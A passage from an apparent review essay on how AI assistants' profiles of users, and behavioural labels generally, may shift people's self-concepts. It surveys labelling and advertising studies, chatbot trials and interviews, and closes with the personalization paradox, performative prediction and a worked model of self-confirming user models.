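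The *Barnum effect* is people's readiness to accept vague, general descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves. In the classic demonstration, from 1949, Bertram Forer gave 39 psychology students a personality test and then what looked like individual results. Every student received the same text, which Forer had compiled largely from an astrology book, and on average they rated its accuracy 4.3 out of 5. *Personality assessment usage and mental health among Chinese adolescents* says that flattering content, a source that seems scientific and a procedure that seems professional all strengthen the effect. KnowMe had the last two. A journalist who tried the same algorithm was told that she was "consistent" and enjoyed familiar routines, which many people would say of themselves.

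Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, looked for the same tendency in people's responses to AI. The 238 participants played a simulated investment game and answered questionnaires about astrology and personality. They then read invented predictions about how they would invest, supposedly from an AI system, from astrology and from personality psychology. Half received favourable predictions and half unfavourable ones. People found the favourable predictions more valid, personal, reliable and useful. Those who believed the astrology also tended to believe the AI. A positive attitude to AI made a significant difference to belief, but a reflective style of thinking did not.

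The Barnum effect can explain why people accept a label without being changed by it. If a woman reads that she sometimes doubts her decisions and says "that's me", she probably thought so already, so she has accepted the label without changing. High accuracy ratings for a profile from KnowMe or an assistant are therefore poor evidence that the profile is right or that it has had an effect. To show an effect, researchers need a comparison group, as in the watch experiment, or measurements from before and after people see the profile. They could test whether a profile is right by giving some people a stranger's profile and checking whether they rate it lower.

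### Tidy children, promising pupils and voters

Older experiments used labels that people stated outright. *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* (Miller, Brickman and Bolen, 1975) studied three fifth-grade classes in Chicago. For about a week, adults repeatedly told one class that its pupils were neat and tidy, told a second that its pupils should be, and left the third alone. The class told it was tidy littered least, and it was still ahead two weeks later, when most of the second class's improvement had worn off. A second experiment, on arithmetic, also found that telling children they were able or hard-working did more than urging them to be. But the littering experiment had only one class per treatment, so an unusually orderly class or a persuasive teacher could account for some of the difference.

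The best-known study of expectations is *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), by Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson. They told primary school teachers, but not the pupils, that a test had identified certain children who were about to make rapid progress. The researchers had in fact picked these children, about a fifth of the school, at random. Over the year the chosen children gained about 12 IQ points, against about 8 for the others, and most of the advantage was in the two youngest grades. Critics objected that the test was unsuitable for children so young.

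Decades of further research have confirmed that teachers' expectations can affect how pupils do, but the effects now look much smaller. *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Jussim and Harber, 2005) reviewed 35 years of this research and put the typical effect at a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.2, which means that expectations explain between 1% and 4% of the differences in how pupils do. The effects seemed more likely to fade over time than to build up. Teachers' expectations predict results mostly because teachers are fairly good judges of their pupils. The review did find signs of larger effects among pupils from stigmatized groups, so low expectations may badly harm some children even though the average effect is small.

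In an analysis of 18 experiments, Stephen Raudenbush (1984) found that false information about pupils had almost no effect when teachers had already known them for more than two weeks. By then the teachers had presumably formed their own opinions and gave the researchers' claims little weight.

Bryan and colleagues tested a much subtler label in *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self* (2011). In their experiments, they asked people how important it was to them either "to vote" in the next day's election or "to be a voter" in it. The noun was meant to make voting a way to claim an identity. In the 2009 election for governor of New Jersey, 90% of those who got the noun voted, against 79% of those who got the verb, which would be a remarkably large effect for such a small change in a survey's wording.

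Gerber and colleagues (2016) tested the "voter" wording on several thousand people before primary elections in three states and found no effect. Bryan and colleagues replied that few people cared about those primaries, so being a voter in them was not much of an identity. Gerber and colleagues ran another test and again found no effect, but in 2019 Bryan and other colleagues re-analysed the data and argued that there was one. Even on the most favourable interpretation, the wording works only in some elections, so it would be unwise to assume that an assistant can change people by choosing a particular noun.

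### From the label to the change

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory is one explanation of how labels work. Bem argued that people often don't know their own attitudes directly and infer them from their behaviour, as an observer would. A label based on someone's browsing makes that inference for them. This would explain why labels based on age and gender had no effect in the restaurant experiment, since neither is a behaviour.

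People may also help make a label plausible. Petro (2020), in *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, reviews interview studies in which people looked at the interests Google or Facebook had inferred for them. When an inference was wrong, many searched for something they might have done to cause it instead of concluding that the algorithm had made a mistake.

A second explanation is that people want to be consistent, especially in front of others. In one experiment that Petro describes, people prepared in writing for an interview in which they would present themselves in a certain way. They came to see themselves that way only if they thought the interview would happen. Petro suspected that targeted advertisements work similarly, by reminding people that somebody has been watching. In her own experiment, however, a sense of being in public did not explain the changes in self-concept. With 120 people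 in five groups, she could easily have missed a modest effect.

Both accounts require the person to know or guess the label, but a label can also change people who are unaware of it, by changing how others treat them. In a 1977 experiment by Snyder, Tanke and Berscheid, men talked by telephone to women they had never met. Each man first saw a photograph of either an attractive or an unattractive woman and was led to believe she was the person on the line, though she never was. Judges who heard only the women's side of the conversations found them warmer and more sociable when their partners believed they were attractive. The women did not know about the photographs and were responding to men who were friendlier to them.

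Workplace software can set off the same process. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues (2024) discuss company systems that identify which employees know about which subjects. An employee whom the system misses may get fewer questions and fewer invitations to collaborate, and so have fewer chances to develop expertise.

### When people refuse the label

A label that people don't believe tends to have little effect. *Overweight or about right?* describes an experiment that gave participants false feedback about their body weight. Among the 101 who found the feedback credible, those told they were heavier than average rated themselves heavier, relative to other people, than those told the opposite. The difference was 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large. The feedback had no effect on the 51 who rejected it. However, believers and doubters may have differed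 from the start, and the self-rating question came close to asking people to repeat what they had just been told.

People also differ in whether they accept false claims about their past. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* reviews experiments in which researchers gave people invented information about their childhoods. On average, people became more confident that the events had happened, but clear believers were usually a minority, between 18% and 53% depending on the study. An average shift can therefore come mainly from a few people who change a lot.

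People may reject an advertisement and still be affected by the label it implies, as when someone refuses to click on an advertisement for a weight-loss programme but feels fatter for having seen it. Summers and colleagues expected people to reject unflattering labels in particular, citing earlier research in which negative labels had "minimal impact", according to B&T's *Are Targeted Ads Impacting Our Self Esteem?* *Investigating the Effects of Behavioral Targeting Ads on Consumers' Purchase Decisions* partly supports them, since it found that targeted advertisements did better than ordinary ones only when the implied label was positive. However, this finding is about how people responded to the advertisements, so it doesn't show that they rejected the labels.

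Petro measured self-concept and found some evidence that unflattering advertisements can temporarily shift it. *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection* reports a stronger result from a memory experiment. People who received fake feedback that their performance was below average later rated their general memory 0.62 standard deviations lower than a control group did. Fake praise had no measurable effect. The negative feedback may have had more influence than the advertisements because a test score looks like a fact about one's performance, while an advertisement is easy to dismiss as a sales pitch. These results make it unsafe to assume that people only take up labels they like.

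People also object to being put in a group. UCLA Anderson Review's *Ads Using Personalized Tracking Raised Privacy Concerns. The Substitute Isn't Problem-Free* describes a Facebook campaign that showed more than 135,000 women an advertisement for a new alcoholic drink. When the text began "You're a woman", 0.86% clicked, compared with 1.39% when it did not mention gender. The gap disappeared in a later campaign that gave a reason for the label by pointing out nutrients in the drink that were relevant to women.

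People can also feel labelled by what they are not shown. Morgan recalls that users of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, protested against "discrimination" when they did not receive an advertisement for BMW cars. Many found it humiliating that a company had mined their data and then ignored them.

### From advertisements to assistants

Of these cases, KnowMe is probably the most similar to an assistant. A user who asks an assistant what it knows about her also gets a fluent paragraph about herself from a source she may consider expert. If she behaves like the KnowMe volunteers, she will be slow to correct the description.

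The plausibility condition also applies to assistants, and it gives them an advantage over most advertisers. In Dash and colleagues' analysis, most of the memories ChatGPT had saved restated or paraphrased something the user had said, so users will often recognise them. The man in the email example did ask for four checks in a week. If the hot chocolate result is a guide, the label "anxious" would more easily strengthen a tendency he already had than create a new one. This change is hard to detect because the label was partly true at the start.

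Few people notice that an advertisement is targeted. By one 2015 estimate that Oetting cites, fewer than one in ten knew what the small blue triangle on such advertisements meant. An assistant that explains a restaurant recommendation by the user's dislike of cramped seating is much more open. The user can then correct any mistake, but she also learns that the system has drawn a conclusion about her from her behaviour, and that knowledge is what gave the advertisements their effect. An assistant that doesn't explain its recommendations avoids this, but it can still change her through how it treats her, as the men on the telephone changed the women.

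The classroom research gives some reason to doubt that daily treatment must add up to a large change. Teachers see their pupils for most of a year, and the effects are still usually small. But pupils get a new teacher every year, who may see them differently, whereas an assistant can keep the same note about a user for as long as the user keeps the account. A teacher with a whole class also can't adjust every sentence to one child. The classroom results don't show what happens without those limits.

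The advertising experiments are even further from daily use, since each relied on a single advertisement. Petro distinguishes a stable core self-concept from a "working" one that shifts with the situation, and expects advertisements to affect only the working one. The experiments also lacked a fourth step, in which the person's changed behaviour reaches the system. On a real advertising network, a student who bought the Eatery 21 coupon would have added to the evidence that he had sophisticated tastes, and the next advertisement might well have been for the watch.

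## What experiments with chat assistants show

The advertising experiments suggest that one advertisement can change how people see themselves, at least briefly. Researchers have run fewer such experiments with chat assistants, and the two most relevant each address only part of the question. In one, people rated their own personalities before and after a chat, but the chatbot had no profile of them. In the other, the chatbot had profiles of its users, but the researchers measured very little about how they saw themselves.

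### Twenty traits before and after a chat

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, tested whether people see themselves as more like a chatbot after talking to it. The 92 American adults who completed the experiment first used 20 sliders, from 0 to 100%, to rate how well words such as "cheerful", "organized" and "jealous" described them. They then chatted with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes and rated themselves again. The researchers randomly gave half of them a list of personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and gave the other half impersonal topics, such as why cats are so popular on the internet.

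To measure the chatbot's personality, the researchers had GPT-4o rate itself on the same 20 traits 100 times and averaged the results. Participants rated the chatbot too, and across the 20 traits their average ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with its own. Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot can have a personality, but these ratings seem to capture how GPT-4o comes across.

Li and colleagues then calculated how far each person was from the chatbot. They wrote each rating as a number between 0 and 1, took the difference between the person's rating *u* and the chatbot's rating *c* on each trait, ignored the sign, and added up the differences:

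$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{20} |u_i - c_i|$$

Suppose there were only two traits, and the chatbot scored 0.79 for cheerful and 0.09 for jealous. A woman who rates herself 0.60 and 0.30 is 0.19 away on the first trait and 0.21 away on the second, so her total distance from the chatbot is 0.40. If she rates herself 0.65 and 0.25 after the chat, her distance is 0.14 + 0.16 = 0.30, and she has moved 0.10 closer. With 20 traits, the largest possible distance is 20.

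Among people who discussed personal topics, the average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83. In the other group it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.026). If the topic made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in about one in 40 such experiments.

These changes are small. A fall of 0.36 over 20 traits is less than two points per trait on the 100-point slider. The impersonal group moved by almost one point, so personal topics added about one point per trait. People's answers changed by about eight points per trait on average between the two surveys, and only a small part of that was net movement towards the chatbot.

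Only 13 of the 1,919 turns of conversation mentioned any of the 20 traits, so the chatbot was not simply telling people what they were like. Li and colleagues think that people picked up the chatbot's character from the way it wrote and came to see their own as similar, as happens when people talk to each other. Of the 46 people in the personal-topic group, 13 (28%) said they had noticed a change in how they saw themselves, so any change in the others went unnoticed.

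This experiment tests only uptake, one of the four steps in the loop, and does so without a label. GPT-4o had no stored profile of anyone. It could have inferred things about people as they chatted, but the researchers did not measure what it inferred or whether it treated people differently as a result. They were looking for the influence of the chatbot's own personality, which was much the same for everyone. A shared personality would make users more alike, whereas separate user models could make them less alike, for example by making one user more anxious and another more confident.

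In the personal-topic group, participants' ratings became slightly more alike, and the average distance between two people fell from 5.32 to 5.07. Li and colleagues tested this change on all 1,035 possible pairs and got a very low p-value, but those pairs come from only 46 people. Each person belongs to 45 pairs, so one person's unusual change affects all 45, and the test treats them as separate pieces of evidence. Whether other groups would also converge is therefore much less certain than the p-value implies. A test that resampled people instead of pairs would give a fairer answer.

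### The chatbot's character or a pleasant chat

A simpler explanation for the main result is that the chats slightly improved users' opinions of themselves. Twelve of the 20 traits are favourable, such as "generous" and "sincere", and eight are unfavourable, such as "selfish" and "whiny". GPT-4o gave itself at least 65 out of 100 on every favourable trait and at most 17 on every unfavourable one, so users who saw themselves slightly more favourably after a chat would usually end up closer to the chatbot, even if its personality had no influence on them. The personal topics seem likely to make people feel better about themselves, since they included the user's most treasured memory, the best gift they had ever received and an accomplishment they were proud of.

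The average ratings fit this explanation well. All eight unfavourable traits fell, with stinginess going from 35 to 29 and crankiness from 32 to 26, and eight of the twelve favourable traits rose. But they would also fit if people had moved towards the chatbot. The two explanations predict different things only for favourable traits on which people already rated themselves above the chatbot. On those, becoming more like the chatbot means lowering one's rating, while feeling better about oneself means raising it. There were four such traits:

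| Trait | Chatbot | Participants before | Participants after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| Organized | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 |

Two of the averages moved away from the chatbot and two moved towards it, and only loyalty changed by more than a point. These results don't favour either explanation.

Across all 20 traits, the average participant's ratings became more favourable by a total of about 44 points, but came only about 25 points closer to the chatbot's. If people had only moved towards the chatbot's ratings, each point of improvement would have brought them a point closer, so some must have moved past those ratings or further away from them. Random variation between the two surveys could produce part of this gap, so it is only mild evidence for the simpler explanation.

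Li and colleagues also found that people who moved closer to the chatbot enjoyed the conversation more. In their account, becoming more alike helps people read the chatbot accurately, which makes them feel that they and the chatbot see things the same way, and so they enjoy the chat more. However, the enjoyment could have come first. Someone who enjoyed talking about a favourite holiday may well feel more cheerful and less cranky when they rate themselves again.

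Every participant had a chat, so the experiment can't show how much people's ratings would change if they just answered the same questions twice. Li and colleagues reply that such drift would have affected both groups. That is a good defence of the comparison between topics, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot's personality was responsible. People might have changed just as much by writing about their treasured memories in a diary. A better test would vary the chatbot's personality, perhaps by making one version cranky and disorganized, and see whether its users rated themselves as crankier. Li and colleagues suggest experiments of this kind.

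Nobody checked whether the new ratings lasted until the next day. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) also reports that people only temporarily gave more priority to personally focused values after interacting with language models. It mentions that a chat might also affect someone because people who tailor a message to a listener later tend to remember and judge its subject in line with what they wrote. A user who plays up her worries because the assistant responds well to them could come to believe they are as bad as she made them sound.

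### Five days of personalized advice

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot information about its users. The 992 participants first filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, values, hobbies and recent life events. They then talked to the chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, on topics such as setting boundaries and preparing for a difficult conversation.

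The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version started afresh every day. The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, which grew each day. The survey version received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from the questionnaire. The researchers told Gemini to use everyday language, so it would describe someone who scored high on neuroticism as a person who "often worries or feels stressed". For some participants, the chatbot may therefore have had a note much like the one in the email example.

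On a seven-point scale, participants rated the memory version 0.80 points more personalized than the control version, and the survey version 0.94 points more. But personalization made no significant difference to most of what the researchers measured. Participants chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the chatbot, and the average scores were 4.16 for the control version, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile. Closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups over the five days.

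The measure closest to self-concept was self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can deal with problems on their own. Neither kind of personalization changed it significantly. The results are precise enough that an average effect of much more than a tenth of a point on the 1-to-5 scale is unlikely.

This is good evidence that five days of personalization did not make people more or less confident on average, but it is much weaker evidence against looping. If the chatbot made people with confident profiles slightly more confident and people with anxious profiles slightly less confident, the average could stay the same. To find such an effect, the researchers would have had to check whether each person moved towards their own profile, but they measured personality only in the first questionnaire.

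The profiles also gave the chatbot little that could surprise the participants, because they came from the participants' own answers and the researchers told the model not to speculate beyond them. If a chatbot treats a woman who has described herself as a worrier as one, she may worry more or find it harder to stop, but she has not received a new label. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they tested stated attributes, not inferred ones. They tested the effects of treatment and mostly skipped the inference that normally comes before it in the loop.

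The researchers also told the model to personalize subtly, using information about users without mentioning it. For example, it should recommend the library as "a good, quiet spot to study" instead of telling users that they liked quiet places. Participants could therefore notice that the answers suited them without knowing which trait the personalization was based on, which may have weakened any implied label.

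### Advice, human advisers and disclosure

After the first day, people with either personalized version of the chatbot were less willing than the control group to act on its recommendations. The difference was 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the survey profile, on a seven-point scale. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know its users too soon may strike them as presumptuous.

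That can't be the whole explanation, because on the first day the memory version had no more information about its users than the control version did. Like the survey version, it had a long set of instructions on how to personalize, and the researchers note that these may be responsible. Perhaps they made the advice worse, or made the chatbot sound better informed than it was. After the first day, willingness to follow advice rose in all three groups, and fastest in the survey group.

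The researchers also asked people before and after the study how comfortable they would be asking for advice from a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert such as a therapist. By the end, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot than asking any of the humans. People in the control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking humans, but those in the survey group had not. The survey group ended 0.30 points above the control group in comfort with asking experts. The difference for friends, 0.25 points, was just short of statistical significance.

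Akbulut and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that a chatbot working from a large file feels like a machine, while one that remembers yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and so competes with friends. No group went without a chatbot for the week, so something else could have caused the fall in comfort with humans, such as spending five days thinking about difficult relationships. The evidence from the gap between the survey and control groups is stronger, because the researchers assigned people to those groups at random.

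One exploratory result concerns new evidence, the last step of the loop. People revealed more personal details as the days went by, with the number per conversation growing by about 0.25 a day in the memory group and 0.16 in the group without memory. Yet the two groups gave similar answers when asked how intimate the conversations had been. If the result holds up, a chatbot that remembers its users may receive more personal details from them without their realizing it. That would make the user model larger, but it would not show that the person had changed.

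### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Five days may be too short to change someone's self-concept. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers altered the activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At one extreme it was warm and jokey and claimed to have feelings, and at the other it was cold and formal. They also randomized whether the chatbot could draw on a person's earlier chats, and whether they discussed emotional matters or British politics.

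As in the DeepMind study, people noticed the memory but were not much affected by it. They rated how much the chatbot remembered at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Memory did not make the chatbot more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it had no effect on people's emotional or social health. It made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend and less of a tool, by 3 points out of 100, and made AI seem slightly more conscious, by 4.5 points.

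A chatbot can make people feel that it knows them even if it has no memory of them. Among participants whose chatbot had no access to earlier chats, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalized than the others did. The restaurant advertisement similarly led people to believe, wrongly, that somebody had drawn a conclusion about them.

The chatbot's warmth had much larger effects than its memory. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended, and after four weeks they were about 6 points more inclined to look for AI companionship in future. Across the trial, 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while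 liking it less. The researchers estimate that one additional person fell into this pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had only one conversation. A month later, the warmth of that conversation had made no significant difference to whether they wanted AI companionship. Repeated use therefore seems to have produced a change that a single chat did not, although the researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random. This is a reason not to use short experiments to predict what months of use would do, since the effects of a single chat could build up or wear off. Warm versions, for instance, slightly improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the four weeks. If the people in Li and colleagues' experiment were mainly feeling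 cheerful, the change in their self-ratings might have faded too.

The four-week trial changed a preference and some beliefs about AI among participants. Kirk and colleagues did not ask people to describe their own traits, and they set the chatbot's warmth at random, not according to anything it had inferred about a user. The trial shows that weeks of a certain kind of treatment can change what people want, which is uptake in the broad sense, but it doesn't show that people became more like a description of themselves.

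*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports similar results. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and said before and after whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. The support was better only for people who had chosen it, but these preferences shifted even among those who had not.

### When AI rewrites a person's story

The assistants in these trials mostly avoided telling people who they were. In *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, October 2026), the AI told people this very directly, by rewriting their own accounts of their lives. Twenty-eight people, nearly all of them graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account using cognitive reframing, a therapy technique that replaces harsh thoughts with more balanced ones. The new version was still in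 the first person, so participants read a more hopeful account of themselves in what was supposed to be their own voice.

Participants rated both texts on scales from 1 to 5. On average, they rated the rewritten version 0.61 points closer to the person they wanted to be, but 1.29 points less like the person they currently were and 1.93 points less like their own writing. Most people also felt better afterwards. Negative emotions fell by 0.61 points on a five-point scale, but without a comparison group it isn't clear how much of this was due to the AI. Writing about a stressful experience might have helped by itself, or people might have calmed down over the hour.

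Some participants were happy to become more like the new description. One said that reading it aloud sounded like promising to act. Others felt worse when they compared themselves with it. One complained that the text was too positive, "making my dark side seem even darker". Another had written about visa problems that kept him from visiting his family. The AI suggested that he could find ways to stay connected, which he dismissed as empty talk. When they could edit the text, several people toned it down. One removed a statement that they would "commit" to embracing a unique identity, because it sounded too certain.

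Readers of KnowMe's personality profiles were much more reluctant to make changes. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues' participants had just written their own version, so they could see exactly what the AI had altered. The researchers had also invited them to highlight, strike out and edit. People who read an assistant's summary of their personality usually have no original to compare it with.

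The ratings in this study are of texts, not of the people who wrote them. A person can think a paragraph describes her ideal self without seeing herself any differently. The study is therefore better evidence of when people accept or reject a description than of whether the description changes them. It was also small, lasted a single session, and took place in the summer of 2024.

### What users say about themselves

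Interviews can cover years of use, but they can't separate the assistant's influence from everything else that happened in that time. In *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 people who had used chatbots as companions for four months to five years. Some said their view of themselves had gradually changed. One had become more confident, but couldn't tell whether this came from the AI's constant affirmation or from working through psychological problems with it. Another felt that putting their views into words for the chatbot had given them a clearer sense of their identity.

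Several people valued being known. One user said of a companion, "Through memories, it can predict why I'm anxious sometimes." This resembles the case of the man with the emails, except that the user knows about the label and welcomes it. The explanation may be correct, but if it is wrong, a user who trusts it has little reason to look for another.

The same user had talked to a separate therapeutic chatbot every day for six months and then deleted it, having learned to analyse social situations alone. In *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) found a similar pattern among 26 young adults, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI for advice about their relationships. Those who found the advice most helpful tended to use AI less over time because they had absorbed what it told them. One had learned to begin difficult conversations by showing empathy, as the AI always did. These people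 seem to have changed, but those who stop using the assistant are no longer part of a feedback loop with it.

Most of Wan and Hwang's participants did not think that AI threatened their identity, but a few were less sure. A teacher who communicated better with AI's help wondered "is that really me?" and worried whether people would accept her without it. Another participant feared losing their uniqueness because other people were getting the same advice. That participant was worried about the convergence that Li and colleagues looked for.

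These accounts help researchers decide what to measure, but they are weak evidence of how often such changes happen. Eom and Renner found their participants on Reddit forums for people with AI companions, where enthusiasts are probably common, and they point out that people's recollections can't show that the chatbot caused a change. Someone who has grown more confident over two years may credit the chatbot when the cause was a new job or a better flat. The interviews also can't reveal changes that people haven't noticed, and most people in Li and colleagues' personal-topic group reported noticing nothing.

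### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave assistants different models of similar people and then tracked those people's self-concepts for months. Researchers could recruit people who rate themselves alike, and randomly give half of their assistants a note that the user likes to plan everything and the other half a note that the user prefers to improvise. Participants would use the assistants as they normally do and rate themselves every month. If user models help make people more like their descriptions, the two groups' self-ratings should diverge, each towards the description in its note. A pleasant chat or a shared chatbot personality would affect both groups in the same way, so neither would easily explain the difference.

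Planning and improvising are good traits for such a test because neither is much more flattering than the other. Researchers would find it hard to justify telling an assistant for six months that a healthy person is anxious. To also test the fourth step, they could let the system update its notes for some groups and freeze them for the others, then see whether the groups with updated notes drifted further.

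The experiment would have to be large to detect a small effect. In Li and colleagues' study, people's answers varied by about eight points per trait within about 15 minutes. With that much variation, a standard calculation gives roughly 1,600 people per group for a good chance of detecting a one-point difference on a single trait. If months of use produced a five-point difference, about 60 per group would be enough, although people's answers would probably also vary more over months than over minutes.

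## How a wrong model can come to look right

The experiments with chat assistants mostly stop at uptake. In ordinary use there is a fourth step, in which the system learns from behaviour it has already influenced. If its first guess about the user was wrong, the evidence that should have corrected the guess may support it instead.

### The personalization paradox

Any system that adapts to its users can run into this problem. *The Personalization Paradox* (Ontañón and Zhu, 2021) traces it to a conflict between modelling people and adapting to them. To model a user's preferences, a system needs to see what she does in a neutral setting, but once the system adapts to her, the setting is no longer neutral.

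They describe two forms of the paradox. In a self-reinforcing loop, the system pushes the user towards its own estimate, whether or not the estimate is right. Suppose Netflix wrongly concludes that a viewer likes only science fiction and recommends nothing else. She can choose only from what she is offered, so she watches more science fiction, and her viewing record then supports the mistake. In the other form, the user becomes a moving target, because the system's actions push her away from its estimate. Suppose Netflix is right that the viewer likes science fiction, but after weeks of little else she would rather watch a documentary.

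The viewer in the self-reinforcing loop may like comedies as much as ever and watch science fiction because it is what she is shown. Her viewing record would look much the same if she had always preferred science fiction, had grown to prefer it, or had little else to choose from. The same problem affects writing. Ontañón and Zhu cite a study in which predictive text led people to write shorter and more predictable sentences. A system that learned someone's style from those sentences would partly be learning from the suggestions.

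Ontañón and Zhu faced this conflict in their work on an app that encouraged people to walk more by showing them other users' step counts. The app learned whether each person tended to look at more active or less active users, and adapted the selection to match. A competition would probably have motivated people, but it would also have pushed them to look at more active users, hiding their own preferences. The researchers left it out, and accept that the app may have motivated people less. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues find a similar trade-off between changing the world and learning from it in a general mathematical setting.

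### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

Economists worried about this long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast would change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can still come true. Suppose a pollster forecasts a candidate's share of the vote, and the forecast sways some voters. A forecast of 0% can't be too high, and a forecast of 100% can't be too low. If the result changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast in that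 range must be exactly right. But that forecast may differ from the result the candidate would have had without a forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues apply the same idea to models that developers keep retraining on new data. A model is *performatively stable* if the data that people produce in response to it give no reason to change it. Write θ for a model's settings, 𝒟(θ) for the data that result from using those settings, and Risk for the average error on a set of data. The settings θ\* are stable if

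$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta^*))$$

Here "arg min" means the settings with the lowest error. The formula compares all possible settings on the data that θ\* itself produced, and none has a lower error on those data than θ\*. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, where "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs."

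Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people's behaviour isn't too sensitive to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions. Stability isn't a reliable sign that the model is good, though a developer might take it as one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which a stable model can be worse than the best available model by any amount.

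Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the model predicts 50%, and the true chance rises by one percentage point for every five points added to the prediction. A model that predicts 75% is then exactly right, and stable. But a model that predicts 83% has a slightly lower average squared error. Its prediction is too high, since the coin now lands heads about 77% of the time, but the higher bias also makes the coin easier to predict. *Performative Power* (2022) distinguishes learning about people from steering them towards more predictable behaviour. Either can make a company's predictions more accurate, so a system that developers select only for accuracy could score better by steering people.

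### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Let *x* be a user's interest in cycling, from 0 to 1, and let *m* be an assistant's estimate of it. In each round the assistant acts on its estimate, perhaps by suggesting bike rides, and the user's interest moves a fraction *a* of the way towards *m*. The assistant then observes the new interest and moves its estimate a fraction *b* of the way towards it:

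$$x_{\text{new}} = x + a(m - x)$$

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + b(x_{\text{new}} - m)$$

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) recommends modelling AI systems and users as two connected systems that each change in response to the other.

Say a user's interest starts at 0.5 and the assistant wrongly estimates it at 0.8, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3. After one round, her interest is 0.53 and the estimate is 0.72. After two rounds they are 0.55 and 0.67, and after ten they are almost equal, near 0.58. If the assistant revises its estimate more slowly, with *b* = 0.05, both settle near 0.71.

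In each round the gap between them shrinks to (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of its previous size, and the user moves by a fraction *a* of whatever gap is left. Adding up all her moves gives the point where both settle, with *x* and *m* standing for the starting values:

$$x + \frac{a(m - x)}{a + b - ab}$$

The table shows the result for different speeds of revision, with *a* = 0.1 throughout.

| Fraction *b* by which the assistant revises | Where both settle | Share of the original gap that the user closes |
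|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully, every round) | 0.53 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 69% |
| 0 (never) | 0.80 | 100% |

In every row the assistant's estimate starts out wrong by 0.3 and ends up right, so someone who tested only the final estimates couldn't tell that they had started out wrong. This is true even in the last row, where the assistant learned nothing and the user changed to match its estimate. Such a model is a *self-confirming user model*, one that becomes accurate because acting on it moved the user towards it.

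The table also shows that slower revision moves the user further, because the assistant acts on its mistake for longer. This makes it more worrying that language models keeping profiles of invented users never withdrew an inference that the user contradicted. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that should be easier to revise. The design is based on the idea that each interaction "both reveals and updates" the user's preferences, and it stores every belief about the user with its evidence, its scope and whether it is still current.

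Faster revision can cause errors that the example doesn't show. Real behaviour is noisy, so an assistant that fully revised its estimate every time would conclude from one question about a bicycle for a nephew's birthday that the user loves cycling.

### What the example leaves out

The user in the example has no settled interest to return to. Suppose instead that each round also pulls her interest 1% of the way back towards 0.5. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, both her interest and the estimate then end up at 0.5, but the remaining shift takes about 85 rounds to halve. A temporary influence could therefore last for months.

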